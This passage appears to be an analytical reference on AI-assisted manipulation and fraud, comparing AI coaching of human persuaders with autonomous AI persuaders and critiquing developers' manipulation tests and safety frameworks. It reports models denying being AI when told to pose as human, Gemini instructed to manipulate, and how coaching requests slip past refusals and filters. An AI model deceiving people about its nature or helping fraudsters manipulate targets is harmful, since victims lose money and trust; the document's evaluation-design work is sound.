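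When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. But nearly all of those who had voiced suspicions during the week had talked themselves out of them. The researchers attributed the later accuracy to hindsight. Choosing the more machine-like of two partners is also much easier than suspecting one without a hint. Asking the partner directly would not have helped. In a separate test, three leading models told to pose as a human denied being an AI in all 300 attempts.

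The human partners in the experiment had no AI help, so it lacks the most important comparison for coaching. If workers in the compounds now use ChatGPT every day, the 18% compliance rate for human partners may represent a kind of scammer who is disappearing. To match the AI, coaching would have to raise compliance from 18% to 46%, a U of about 2.5, compared with 1.26 for deals closed in the older bargaining experiment. A scam worker could still come close to the AI's rate by pasting in all of its replies without reading them.

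### What the known cases leave out

In one of the best-known AI frauds, an employee in Hong Kong transferred about HK$200 million ($25.6 million) in January 2024 after a video meeting with people who looked like colleagues, according to *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026). The fraudsters had used AI to prepare the fake video in advance, but AI neither advised a human speaker during the meeting nor conducted the conversation itself, so the case fits neither arrangement. Ashraf also cites the 46% and 18% figures as direct evidence that AI already outperforms human operators, without mentioning that they come from 22 participants and involved no real scammers.

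Romance scams are not yet fully automated, but Gressel and colleagues consider this inevitable because AI is getting cheaper, police are putting pressure on the compounds, and groups will copy any rival that profits from automating. They expect humans to keep handling the final stage for longer. The insiders' cost argument against automation may already be weaker than when they made it. In this year's trial of the sales agent Javo, an AI conversation cost six cents, though a romance scam takes weeks of messages and would cost far more.

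The interviews would probably have missed a group that had already automated. The researchers found insiders through charities, survivor networks and contacts in the field, and most of those they interviewed had been forced to work for the groups. A group that replaces its workers with AI leaves few survivors to interview and no crowded building for the police to raid. AI companies miss different cases, because they can't observe criminals who run open models on their own computers.

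Automatic filters also catch crude scams better than slow ones. Gressel and colleagues ran three widely used filters on 250 artificial conversations from the first two stages of a romance scam. One filter, which had caught 98% of a set of tax scams, which rely on threats and urgency, flagged 2% of the romance conversations. Another flagged 19%, but every alarm from the three filters was a response to a harmless message. A developer relying on such filters would detect plenty of blatant fraud but hardly any slow trust-building, whether the user was a scam worker looking for a reply or an AI system running the whole chat.

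Victims' reports have the opposite bias, because coaching is harder for a victim to notice than automation. A victim may recognise a clumsy bot, but someone who has spoken to a real person on the phone has little reason to suspect that an AI wrote the messages. Ashraf cites 859,532 complaints to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2024, with losses of $16.6 billion. The complaint count does not show how many of the fraudsters had AI help, and many of the victims could not have known.

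## How much coaching adds, and when it beats automation

Victims' reports can't show how much coaching adds, so an estimate has to come from workplaces and laboratories. Two more trials are relevant, in addition to those of support staff, debaters and phishing emails.

*SalesRLAgent* (2025) presents a tool that guides sellers during live conversations. Its developers randomly gave the tool to some of 217 sellers and followed 12,433 conversations over 90 days. They report a 43.2% increase in conversion for the sellers who had it.

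In the other trial, which concerns practice coaching, a large financial services company randomly assigned 265 employees to get performance feedback from either an AI system or a human manager (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021, *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*). The AI found more mistakes and recommended more corrections for each one, and employees who received its feedback performed 12.9% better.

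The table lists the uplift ratios (U, performance with AI divided by performance without it).

| Study | Kind of help | What it measured | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, all staff | Real-time | Output: problems resolved per hour | 1.15 |
| The same, least skilled fifth | Real-time | Output: problems resolved per hour | 1.36 |
| The same, all staff | Real-time | Success: share of chats resolved | 1.02 |
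| Ni and colleagues, access to the tool | Real-time | Satisfaction: share of ratings of 3 or more out of 5 | 1.02 |
| The same, use in every chat | Real-time | Satisfaction: share of ratings of 3 or more out of 5 | 1.08 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Real-time | Success: share of negotiations ending in a deal | 1.26 |
| *SalesRLAgent* | Real-time | Success: conversion rate | 1.43 |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 experiment | Human review of AI drafts | Success: share of people who clicked | 1.04 |
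| Hackenburg and colleagues, debaters | Practice | Success: size of the opinion shift | 1.1 |
| Tong and colleagues | Practice, compared with a human coach | Job performance | 1.13 |

Averaging this column would mix gains in speed with gains in persuasion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that support staff with the AI tool handled about 15% more chats per hour. The share of chats they resolved rose from 82% by 1.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Some of the extra speed came from running more chats at once, which a phone seller can't do. Chats also became 8.5% shorter, so someone who holds one conversation at a time could fit in about 9% more.

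The 43% in *SalesRLAgent* is an outlier, and some of it may not come from persuasion. Sellers said the tool helped them spot promising customers early and divide their time to match. Choosing customers well can raise sales a lot on its own. Xing Liu (2024) analysed a randomised experiment at a large Chinese insurance agency, which gave some agents AI estimates of how much each person wanted insurance. Those agents' sales rose by 14%, even though they could already see the online behaviour behind the estimates. For a similar reason, the table leaves out the near-doubling of credit-card sales reported by the Translational Research Center, where an AI opened the calls and passed on the interested customers.

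### The gain per conversation for novices and experts

No direct test of live suggestions from a modern language model is available, so the ranges below are this reference's own judgement-based estimates, not confidence intervals.

Real-time coaching probably raises a novice's success rate by 5 to 30%, so someone who succeeds in 10% of conversations would succeed in 10.5 to 13%. The upper figure is the 26% gain in deals closed in the bargaining experiment by Zhou and colleagues, rounded up. The lower figure is between the 2% gain in resolved chats for the average support worker and the 8% gain in satisfaction that Alibaba's staff would get from using the tool in every chat. Novices should gain at least 5%, because the weakest staff gained most in both trials.

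For experts, the range is from a 5% loss to a 10% gain. The gain comes from the debaters, and the possible loss comes from the best support staff, who resolved slightly fewer of their customers' problems with the tool at both the software company and Alibaba. Those losses were only 1 or 2%, but bad suggestions could do more damage in a conversation harder than one about a refund.

This evidence is weak. Only *SalesRLAgent* and the non-randomised bargaining experiment measured persuasion with live coaching. The debaters were coached only during practice, and the confidence interval for their gain implies a U between about 0.9 and 1.3. Results from the trial that Bloom and Moore registered could replace much of this guesswork.

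Both ranges apply to persuaders who follow only some of the AI's suggestions, as most workers do. Support staff followed 38% of the suggestions they received, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Access to the AI increased the number of problems resolved per hour by 10% among the fifth of staff who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month, and by close to 25% among the fifth who followed the most. At Alibaba, only 6% of the workers with access to the assistant used it in every chat.

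A persuader who pasted the AI's every message unread could gain much more. The AI in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues won over opponents 1.4 to 2 times as often as the human groups, so pasting might raise a person's success rate by 40 to 100% in text chats on similar topics. Pasting can bring a persuader up to the AI's level, but no higher unless being human itself makes them more persuasive.

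### A model of cost and reach

A higher success rate is only one way to get more people to do what the persuader wants. Successes per hour also depend on the number of conversations:

coached successes per hour = n × k × g × p × u

autonomous successes per hour = m × q

Here n is the number of human persuaders, k is how many conversations each holds per hour without AI, and p is their unaided success rate. Coaching multiplies k by g and p by u. The autonomous persuader gets m conversations per hour and has a success rate of q.

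Suppose 100 persuaders each hold four conversations an hour and succeed in 10% of them. Without AI they have 40 successes an hour. If coaching lets them hold 15% more conversations and changes nothing else, they have 46. If they are also novices and u is 1.3, the top of the estimated range, they have about 60.

In the trial by Tannenbaum, an AI conversation cost 1.8% as much as a human one, so the budget for those 400 unaided conversations would pay for about 22,200 AI conversations an hour. At a success rate of 10%, 2,220 of them would succeed, 48 times as many as the coached team's 46.

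Setting q equal to p is a reasonable starting point. Tannenbaum's AI sold as well as human staff, and the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues found no difference on average between AI and humans. But about three-quarters of the variation between its studies reflected real differences rather than chance, so q may be well above or below p in any particular setting.

Paying for 22,200 conversations is not the same as getting them. The coached team has more successes if the AI gets fewer than 460 conversations an hour, which is about 2% of what it could afford. If c is the cost of an AI conversation divided by the cost of a human one, this break-even share is

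r = c × g × u × p / q

The human team's size and pace cancel out, because a bigger team also means a bigger budget for the AI. The table keeps g at 1.15 and varies the other terms.

| Assumption | Break-even share |
|---|---|
| AI costs 1.8% as much as a human and is equally persuasive; u = 1 | 2.1% |
| The same, but coaching raises success by 30% | 2.7% |
| The same as the first row, but AI succeeds half as often | 4.1% |
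| The same as the first row, but AI succeeds a fifth as often | 10% |
| AI costs 18% as much and is equally persuasive | 21% |
| AI costs 18% as much and succeeds a fifth as often | 104% |
| AI costs 46% as much and is equally persuasive | 53% |
| AI costs the same and is equally persuasive | 115% |
| AI costs the same and succeeds 2.5 times as often | 46% |

Above 100%, the coached team wins even if the AI gets every conversation it can afford.

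The break-even depends far more on the cost of human labour than on how well the coaching works. Raising novices' gain in success rate from zero to the top of the range shifts the break-even only from 2.1% to 2.7%. At the Chinese lender that Choi and colleagues studied, a human call cost about 13 cents in fixed pay. If an AI call cost six cents, as a chat did in Tannenbaum's trial, c would be 46% and, to break even, the AI would need more than half of the conversations it could afford. The comparison is rough because a 47-second phone call and a sales chat are different kinds of work.

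The last two rows resemble a scam compound, where forced labour may still be cheaper than AI, putting c above 100%. Coaching would then win outright if success rates were equal. But in the week-long experiment by Gressel and colleagues, an AI got people to comply 2.5 times as often as humans did. With that advantage, automation could win even at the same price, as long as the AI got at least half of the conversations paid for.

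The model leaves out the cost of building the AI and the cost of the coaching software. It also treats all targets as equally promising. A persuader normally contacts the best prospects first, so the AI's 20,000th conversation would probably go worse than its 400th, and the figure of 2,220 successes is too high. This affects the 2% break-even less, because the AI could match the coached team by talking to the same 460 people.

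### A short list of targets

An AI's ability to hold more conversations doesn't help when the number of targets is small. Suppose a fraudster wants to deceive the 1,000 employees of one company and can approach each of them only once. The coached team in the example could contact them all in a little over two hours, so the AI's extra capacity gives it no advantage. Coaching then wins whenever the coached humans' success rate, p × u, is higher than the AI's, q. If humans without coaching and the AI each succeed 10% of the time, a u of 1.15 produces 115 successes against the AI's 100.

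In text chats about policy, though, the AI is much more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 estimates of how persuasive individual people were, including separate ones for the debaters before and after coaching. The highest was a shift of 9.9 percentage points, for a coached debater. The AI's average shift was 13.9 points, about 40% larger.

The AI's lead was smaller with sympathetic targets. It was 8.7 percentage points among targets near the bottom quarter for initial agreement and 3.7 points among those near the top quarter. Some of this difference may reflect how little room sympathetic targets have to move. If not, coaching comes closer to automation when a campaign wants to strengthen its supporters' agreement than when it wants to convert opponents.

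The main weakness of the short-list argument is that most lists of targets aren't short. In a month of 160 working hours, the team could hold 73,600 conversations, enough to reach every adult in a small city. Reaching a million people would take the team about 2,200 hours, more than a working year, while the AI would need about 45 hours on the same budget. An AI can also afford to approach the same person repeatedly. The argument is strongest for a handful of valuable targets, such as executives who can approve large payments.

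### Phone calls, meetings and people the target knows

Any human persuader, coached or not, beats an autonomous AI that can't get into the conversation. A carer who visits an elderly man every day can ask him in person to change his will. An AI could advise the carer between visits, but could hardly take the carer's place.

Relationships give human persuaders access that money can't buy, though each person has only a few of them. Coaching can still reach a huge number of targets if many people use it, because ordinary chatbot users bring their own relationships and don't need to be paid. Suppose a million people each ask a chatbot how to pressure a partner or parent into something, and the advice raises their success rate from 40% to 44%. That adds 40,000 successes. An AI that contacted strangers and succeeded 1% of the time would need four million conversations to match it. At six cents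 each, those would cost about $240,000, which a government or a large criminal group could afford. Unlike the million users, though, that campaign would need someone to organise it.

Humans' advantage over AI is less secure in phone sales. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) describes an AI seller built from recordings of sales calls. Seven experienced evaluators scored its calls and human sellers' calls without knowing which were which. The AI did as well as the humans at opening the call and explaining the product, but worse at answering objections and pressing for the sale, especially in difficult scenarios. It closed much of the gap after the developers revised its instructions and trained it further. The scores don't measure sales or how many people would stay on the line if an AI cold-called them.

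Better AI voices could let automated persuaders work by phone, and personal agents could let them use existing relationships. A personal agent is an AI assistant that acts for its user, for example by sending email from the user's account. A user could tell the agent to keep pressing a relative for a loan, and a fraudster who took over the agent could do the same. The AI would conduct the conversation itself, but the relative would see messages from someone they trust. Automated persuaders would still be unable to meet people in person.

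Personal agents might also protect their users. Tannenbaum expects that AI agents may soon make some purchases for buyers. If such agents also screened calls and messages, they could turn away humans and AI systems the user doesn't know. People the user already knows would still get through, which would make coaching those people more valuable.

### Existing workforces and new recruits

A company with thousands of salespeople can introduce coaching quickly and keep its phone lines, customer lists and reputation. At the software company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, the share of a typical team with access to the tool rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021, and each worker needed only one three-hour training session.

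But much of what a coached workforce achieves would have happened without the coaching. The team of 100 had 40 successes an hour before it got the tool and 46 afterwards, so the tool added six. An AI working alongside the uncoached team could add the same six with 60 conversations an hour, which would cost $3.60. If coaching also raised success rates by 30%, it would add about 20 successes an hour, and the AI would need about 200 conversations to match that, which would cost $12. The coaching software would be the cheaper way to add those 20 only if it cost less than about $19 per worker per month. A large workforce is therefore a good reason to choose coaching only if its members can reach people the AI can't, or if the AI is much less persuasive.

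Coaching can also increase the number of usable persuaders. About 60% of contact-centre workers leave each year, according to industry estimates that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, and replacing one costs $10,000 to $20,000 in the United States. The AI tool they studied reduced departures among newer workers. It also helped workers with less than a month in the job resolve 0.7 more problems per hour, compared with a typical starting rate of about 1.8. A fraud group or political campaign that constantly recruits beginners could benefit similarly.

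Practice coaching suits beginners less well. In the study by Tong and colleagues, the company also randomised whether it told employees that their feedback came from the AI or from a manager, regardless of the true source. Employees who believed that the AI had written their feedback performed 5.4% worse, because they trusted it less and worried about losing their jobs. The effect was stronger among newer employees. Tong and colleagues suggest using AI feedback for veterans and human managers for novices. Luo and colleagues similarly found that the lowest-ranked sellers gained little from a full AI coach.

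Employing novices makes sense only if a human adds something the AI lacks. In text chats, ordinary people shifted opinions by 4.7 percentage points, about a third of the AI's effect. A group whose targets will talk to an AI has little reason to recruit novices and coach them to the AI's level. It has more reason if its targets insist on talking to a person by phone, or if each recruit brings a genuine social media account and a circle of friends.

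### Targets who distrust AI

Distrust lowers q and raises the break-even share in proportion. If an AI conversation costs 1.8% as much as a human one, the 80% drop in sales from the 2019 disclosure experiment raises the break-even share to about 10%. The 11% drop in responses among Chinese truck drivers raises it only to 2.3%. An expensive human team would therefore beat an AI that can reach many people only if distrust were very high.

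Where labour is cheap, a moderate gain from coaching is enough to beat automation. At the Chinese lender's wages and six cents per AI call, the break-even would be about 80% if the AI's success rate were a third lower than that of human callers, as it was for the lender's scripted AI on the first day of calls.

Some of the effect of distrust appears in m instead, because people who hang up at once never have a conversation. A test that counts only completed conversations would leave them out and overstate how persuasive the AI is.

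Fraudsters can escape the penalty by claiming to be human. As synthetic voices improve, meeting face to face may become the only good proof that someone is human. If people then suspect every stranger, the people best placed to use an AI's advice will be those the target already knows.

### From service and sales to manipulation

Nearly all of the numbers behind the model come from honest work. Live suggestions clearly carry over to manipulation, since scam workers already paste ChatGPT's replies into their chats, much as Alibaba's staff send the replies suggested to them. Differences in skill probably carry over too, because crime groups keep their best liars for the final stage, which implies that the others have something to learn. The time savings should also transfer, because typing, translating and looking things up take just as long when the message is a lie.

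Workers' willingness to use manipulative suggestions is less certain. A salesperson may refuse to read out a false deadline or may tone it down, as staff at the loan collection firm seem to have done with unsuitable instructions. This would make u lower for manipulation than for honest selling. Reluctant workers can also warn the target or go to the police, and a coached operation needs many more workers than an automated one. Crime groups reduce this problem by recruiting willing workers and threatening the others. AI developers train models to refuse some requests to deceive, which can lower both u and q. No published study appears to have measured how often staff pass on manipulative suggestions.

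Deception may also widen the AI's lead over humans. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, each persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, assigned at random by labels that only the persuader could see. Claude's success rate was 1.13 times the human persuaders' across all questions, but 1.29 times theirs when both argued for wrong answers. Sales trials may therefore underestimate q relative to p for manipulation, at least until the target catches the AI in a lie.

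The coach might improve too if its designers cared only about getting the money. The support tool's developers trained it to favour empathetic replies and avoid unprofessional language. Dropping such restraints would help both coached and autonomous persuaders, so it wouldn't necessarily change which does better.

Targets differ most. People who contact customer service want help, and most shoppers in a sales chat are already interested in the product. A fraudster's targets usually haven't asked for anything, and many have heard warnings about scams. If wariness cuts p and q by the same proportion, the break-even share doesn't change. But wary people also ignore and block unfamiliar contacts, so both kinds of persuader spend most of their effort finding someone who will reply. An AI can do this cheaply, while a human team has to be paid even for the hours when nobody replies.

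Deception and reluctance might change the ratio of success rates by a factor of two or three, but the cost ratio ranges from 1.8% to more than 100%, depending on what people are paid. The sales evidence is therefore good enough to favour automation where labour is expensive and an AI can easily reach its targets. It can't determine the answer for a scam compound, where workers cost almost nothing and a modest error in q or m would reverse it.

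## What manipulation tests measure and what they miss

AI developers are well placed to supply the missing numbers because some already run persuasion experiments on their new models. But in their published experiments, the AI talks directly to the target, so the results provide little evidence about coaching.

### How Google DeepMind tests a model

In one of the most detailed tests, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants. They ran nine studies, one for each combination of three topics (public policy, investment and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India).

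Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how strongly they supported a policy or how they would split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. About a third then turned over six cards with arguments that favoured one side. The others discussed the topic for at least five exchanges with Gemini, which followed hidden instructions to win them over to one side. Afterwards, everyone gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or staking part of a bonus.

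Half of the chats used a version of Gemini instructed to use particular manipulative tactics. The other half used a version given only the goal and an instruction not to deceive participants or invent facts. The researchers could therefore measure how often the model used manipulative tactics separately from how often it changed people's minds.

A second language model measured attempts at manipulation by looking for manipulative tactics in the public policy chats. Gemini used at least one in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when not. Both rates are rough because the second model, though right on 95% of clear examples, matched human raters on only 57% of difficult ones.

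The table shows how many participants switched sides, among those who had started out on the opposite side from the cards or from Gemini.

| Topic | Read cards | Gemini, not told to manipulate | Gemini, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On investment and public policy, Gemini changed far more minds than the cards did, but telling it to manipulate added only about three percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. On health, it did better than the cards only when told to manipulate. The effects on behaviour were smaller. In the investment studies, 62% of those who talked to the manipulative version staked bonus money on their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. In the health studies, neither version had a significant effect on behaviour.

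Some tactics may backfire. Participants were less likely to change their minds in chats where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the participant's sources of information. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear mainly when a participant was already resisting.

Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a developer that tests a model in one country can't assume the results hold elsewhere.

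The control group is the main limitation for comparing automation with coaching. Cards can't answer questions, so they are a weak baseline, somewhat like the automatic "no service available" message in the shopping trial. Nobody in these studies talked to a human persuader, with or without AI help, so neither the uplift ratio U nor the synergy ratio S can be calculated. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the model only as the manipulator, not as a tool that produces manipulative material for someone else to use. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, writes that Google DeepMind will next study audio, video, images and AI agents. Those additions would make the tests more realistic, but people could still take part only as targets.

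### What the developers' thresholds cover

Large AI developers publish policies that list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons depends on whether a model gives "uplift" to people with low to medium resources, and the threshold for cyberattacks also depends on uplift. Both concern what a person can do with the model's help. The manipulation threshold instead concerns the model's direct effect on people. A model reaches it if it can substantially change beliefs and behaviour "over the course of interactions with the model", with severe harm as a likely result.

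The wording seems to cover only interactions between the model and the person whose beliefs change, and the target of a coached persuader never deals with the model. King's summary supports this reading, because it describes the threshold in terms of "direct human-AI interactions". The wording could also be read more broadly, since a fraudster who asks the model for advice is interacting with it too.

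A model might perform poorly when it phones people itself but double the success rate of 10,000 dishonest callers. On the narrower reading, this model would not reach the manipulation threshold, however much money the callers took, and neither would a model that trained them between calls.

Google could close this gap with a small change. Its general description of the risk, a manipulative model that someone misuses to cause large-scale harm, is already broad enough to include coaching. Google also measures additional harm against a world without generative AI, which is the comparison an uplift test would need. The company calls the manipulation threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

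The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main policy on severe risks, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three areas and no longer includes persuasion. In the announcement, *Updating our preparedness framework*, OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

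In May 2026, OpenAI again included manipulation as a risk category, one of four in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The definition includes using a model to run influence operations or interfere in elections, so it covers coached persuaders as well as autonomous ones. OpenAI sets risk levels for the other three categories (weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control) but not for manipulation. It argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing before release.

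One advantage of monitoring coaching is that the company can see what the persuader asks for. But a swindler and an honest seller may send the same request for a friendlier reply to a hesitant customer, and the company can't see what happens to the target. Gressel and colleagues' tests of filters on romance-scam conversations show how little automatic monitoring may catch when each message looks harmless. A company that looks for harm only after release also won't know beforehand how strong its safeguards need to be.

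Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has no category for persuasion, but one of its cybersecurity outcomes is large-scale loss through fraud, extortion and scams, including romance baiting. To assess this risk, Meta looks for the bottlenecks that limit criminal operations and tests whether a model could remove them. If criminals lacked skilled liars, coaching could count as removing a bottleneck. But most of Meta's examples involve automation, such as an AI that runs tens of thousands of fake accounts. Political manipulation would probably fall outside the framework, because Meta includes only harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy.

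The capability thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research. The policy discusses manipulation as something a misaligned model might do to its own users, not as help it might give a persuader. Anthropic deals with less catastrophic harms through its usage policy and other research, and with legal requirements in separate documents.

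European rules may be broader. The EU's AI Act bans AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues note that both the Act and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Such a definition could cover an AI that coaches a human persuader, because it doesn't depend on who speaks to the target. But the Code seems to leave companies a lot of freedom in practice. OpenAI presents its new framework as its public summary under the Code, even though the framework sets no manipulation levels to test a model against.

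### When a test of the model alone is enough

Leaving out coaching would matter little if a coached human could never succeed more often than the model alone. This limit holds if the human and the AI can reach the same targets in the same way, the AI is the better persuader, and the human adds nothing to the AI's performance, meaning the synergy ratio S is at most 1. Under these conditions, if the AI alone succeeds in 14% of conversations and the human alone in 8%, a coached human will succeed in no more than 14%.

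This is probably a fair description of text chats about public policy, where even champion debaters who had practised against the AI were much less persuasive than it was. If a developer found that a new model was a weak persuader in such chats, and weaker than a previous model, it could reasonably expect the new model to be a weaker coach there too.

Testing the model alone is also cheap and easy to repeat for every new version. It covers autonomous AI persuaders, which are likely to scale manipulation more than AI-coached humans where human labour is expensive and the AI can easily reach its targets. A developer with money for only one kind of test should usually choose this one.

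On the phone, an AI's success rate when it works alone may not limit what a human can achieve with its coaching. Suppose an AI succeeds in 2% of its calls because most people hang up on it, while a human succeeds in 10% without help and 13% with coaching. A test of the model alone would make it look nearly harmless, even though its coaching gives the human 30% more successful calls. The same applies to relatives, colleagues and anyone else who has access to the target that an AI lacks.

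A poor result can also come from weaknesses that a human would correct. In the health studies, participants who talked to the version of Gemini without manipulative instructions rated its helpfulness 2.7 out of 5, compared with 4.3 in the public policy studies, and found it much more repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's built-in safeguards on health topics made it less engaging. A human using Gemini's suggestions could skip the repetition and keep the good arguments, so the poor health results don't rule out Gemini as a useful coach.

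### Models that refuse to manipulate but still give advice

A model that refuses to manipulate a target will do badly in a test that leaves its safeguards on, but it may still help a human manipulate that target. No published experiment appears to have tested the same model in both roles. *PersuSafety*, a benchmark that Akbulut and colleagues describe, tests whether models reject unethical persuasion tasks. Refusal rates are useful, but they don't show how much help a persuader could get by asking for ordinary advice.

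There are good reasons to expect an AI to behave differently as a coach than when it talks to the target itself. An autonomous persuader sees the whole conversation and usually knows what it is trying to achieve. An AI coach may see only a request to translate a message, make it warmer or answer an objection, and the human persuader can add the lie without telling it. Scam workers' daily use of ChatGPT shows that existing safeguards don't block all help with scams, though it doesn't show how many requests the model refused.

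The Google DeepMind studies provide indirect evidence that honest advice would be valuable to a manipulator. Gemini changed almost as many minds about investment and public policy when instructed not to deceive as when instructed to manipulate. A coach that avoids manipulative tactics might therefore give a dishonest persuader most of the persuasive power. The argument is weaker because Gemini used some of these tactics even when instructed not to deceive, and because participants talked to Gemini itself rather than to a person it had coached.

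Developers can get around refusals in a test by using a version of the model that doesn't refuse, as Meta does in some of its evaluations. This shows what the model can do, which matters if someone might remove the safeguards. To learn how much help the public can get, developers also have to test the released version with real people asking for advice.

Making the model refuse more requests would not be a simple solution, because a charity worker and a fraudster may both want help persuading a reluctant donor, and a model that refused both would be much less useful. A test of coaching would at least show how much manipulation such refusals might prevent.

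### A test that includes the human persuader

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro and colleagues argue that developers should test a human alone, an AI alone and a human with AI on the same task. The unaided human should still have ordinary tools such as a search engine, so that the measured effect of the AI doesn't include information anyone could look up. They list nine public evaluations of how much language models help people with harmful tasks. Eight concern chemical or biological threats, one concerns cybersecurity, and none tests persuasion. Several do not report their sample size, and one had only eight people in each group.

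Study participants can't defraud real victims, so Vaccaro and colleagues recommend proxy tasks that resemble the harmful task without causing its damage. They also want evidence that performance on a proxy predicts performance on other tasks. For example, they suggest that a proxy should explain more than a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks before anyone uses it to judge performance on less similar ones.

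Persuasion researchers already have several suitable proxies. The quiz that Liu and colleagues used measures deception well because each question has a known right answer and a wrong answer does the target little harm. The harmless app in the experiment by Gressel and colleagues is better for measuring trust that builds slowly. Phishing emails sent in company security training come closest to real fraud. A developer could check whether the persuaders who gain most from AI help in the quiz also gain most in the security training.

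To adapt the proposal to persuasion, a test would need a fourth group, in which the human passes on the AI's words unchanged.

| Group | Who talks to the target | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | Human | Nothing |
| AI alone | AI | Holds the whole conversation |
| Coached human | Human | Suggests messages, which the human may use, edit or ignore |
| Relaying human | Human | Writes every message, which the human sends or reads aloud unchanged |

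The relaying human shows whether a coached persuader's results come from being human or from choosing well among the AI's suggestions:

coached human / AI alone = (relaying human / AI alone) × (coached human / relaying human)

Suppose an AI succeeds in 10% of phone calls, a human relaying the AI's words in 15%, and a human coached by the AI in 13.5%. Having a human on the line raised the success rate by half, and the coached human's own choices then lowered it by a tenth. Without the relaying group, a developer would see only that the coached human did 1.35 times as well as the AI, and might wrongly conclude that human judgement had improved the AI's advice.

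The test should include novices and experts, since novices are likely to gain more. It should also cover text and voice, since a human's access to targets matters more on the phone. The AI's suggestions must appear within seconds and, on the phone, be short enough to say aloud. Persuaders should earn more when they succeed, so they have a reason to use good advice and to deceive the target when the task calls for it.

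Each persuader should work either with AI or without it for the whole test. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that support staff kept part of their gains when the AI was unavailable, so persuaders who switched between the two would inflate the unaided group's results. Instead of having people switch, the developer could measure everyone's success without AI at the start and adjust for differences in skill.

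The developer should assign each target to a group before anyone contacts them, and count those who hang up or never reply as failures. Targets should know as much about the AI as they would in the use the developer is worried about. A legitimate company's AI would identify itself, while a fraudster's would claim to be human.

The developer should also count manipulative tactics separately in the AI's suggestions and in what the human says. Comparing the two would show how often persuaders refuse to pass on a lie and how often they add one of their own. The developer could use Akbulut and colleagues' method to count the tactics, provided that human reviewers checked the difficult cases. The persuaders would need to know in advance that the task may involve deception, and the targets would need a full explanation afterwards.

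### Choosing a baseline and a danger level

Developers disagree about which tools the unaided human should have. Google's baseline excludes generative AI, and OpenAI compares its models' help with weapons to the tools available in 2021, but Meta's definition of an uplift study allows the control group to use existing AI models. Meta's comparison is useful for deciding whether one more release makes things worse, but it can hide a gradual increase. If each of five successive models raises persuaders' success rates by 5% over the last, U will be only 1.05 in every test, even though the five models together will have raised success rates by about 28%.

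A danger threshold that suits weapons may also be useless for persuasion. Vaccaro and colleagues give a U of 5 as an example of the smallest effect a safety test should be able to detect. If a human phishing expert already gets 54% of people to click, U can be at most 1.85, because the click rate can't exceed 100%. Even at a starting rate of 10%, a U of 5 would mean persuading half of all targets.

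Much smaller gains could do serious damage when many people use the same coach. If 10,000 fraudsters each approach 1,000 people a year, raising their success rate from 1% to 1.3% produces 30,000 more victims a year. A developer should therefore base the danger level on additional victims or losses, which depend on the number of persuaders as well as on U.

### How many targets a test needs

Small gains are expensive to detect. For two groups with success rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of targets needed in each group is

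n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here a is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level, and b is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

A developer would need about 9,700 targets per group to have 80% power to distinguish the 54% and 56% click rates in Heiding and colleagues' phishing experiment. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power, which would require about 16,100 per group, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm.

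The number rises again if each persuader handles many targets, because 20 conversations with one gifted liar provide less information than 20 conversations with different people. The required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of targets per persuader and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between persuaders. With 20 targets each and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. The 9,700 targets become about 18,900, and the developer has to recruit nearly 950 persuaders for each group.

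A full test would have 14 groups: three kinds of human persuader, each with novices and experts in text and voice, plus the AI alone in text and voice. At 9,700 targets per group, that is about 136,000 conversations. If each took 14 minutes, the median in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the human persuaders would work for about 27,000 hours. The experts alone would cost about £1.9 million at £140 an hour, the rate those researchers paid professional canvassers.

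Larger effects take far fewer conversations to detect. To distinguish 10% from 13%, the top of the estimated range for coached novices, a developer would need about 1,800 targets per group at 80% power, before adjusting for each persuader talking to several targets. All 14 groups would then take about 25,000 conversations, roughly a third more than Hackenburg and colleagues ran. To distinguish 10% from 10.5%, the bottom of the range, the developer would need about 58,000 targets per group.

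A realistic test could detect a large gain from coaching but could not rule out a small one. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend that developers who call a model safe show that its effect lies within limits they set in advance, rather than rely on the lack of a significant difference.

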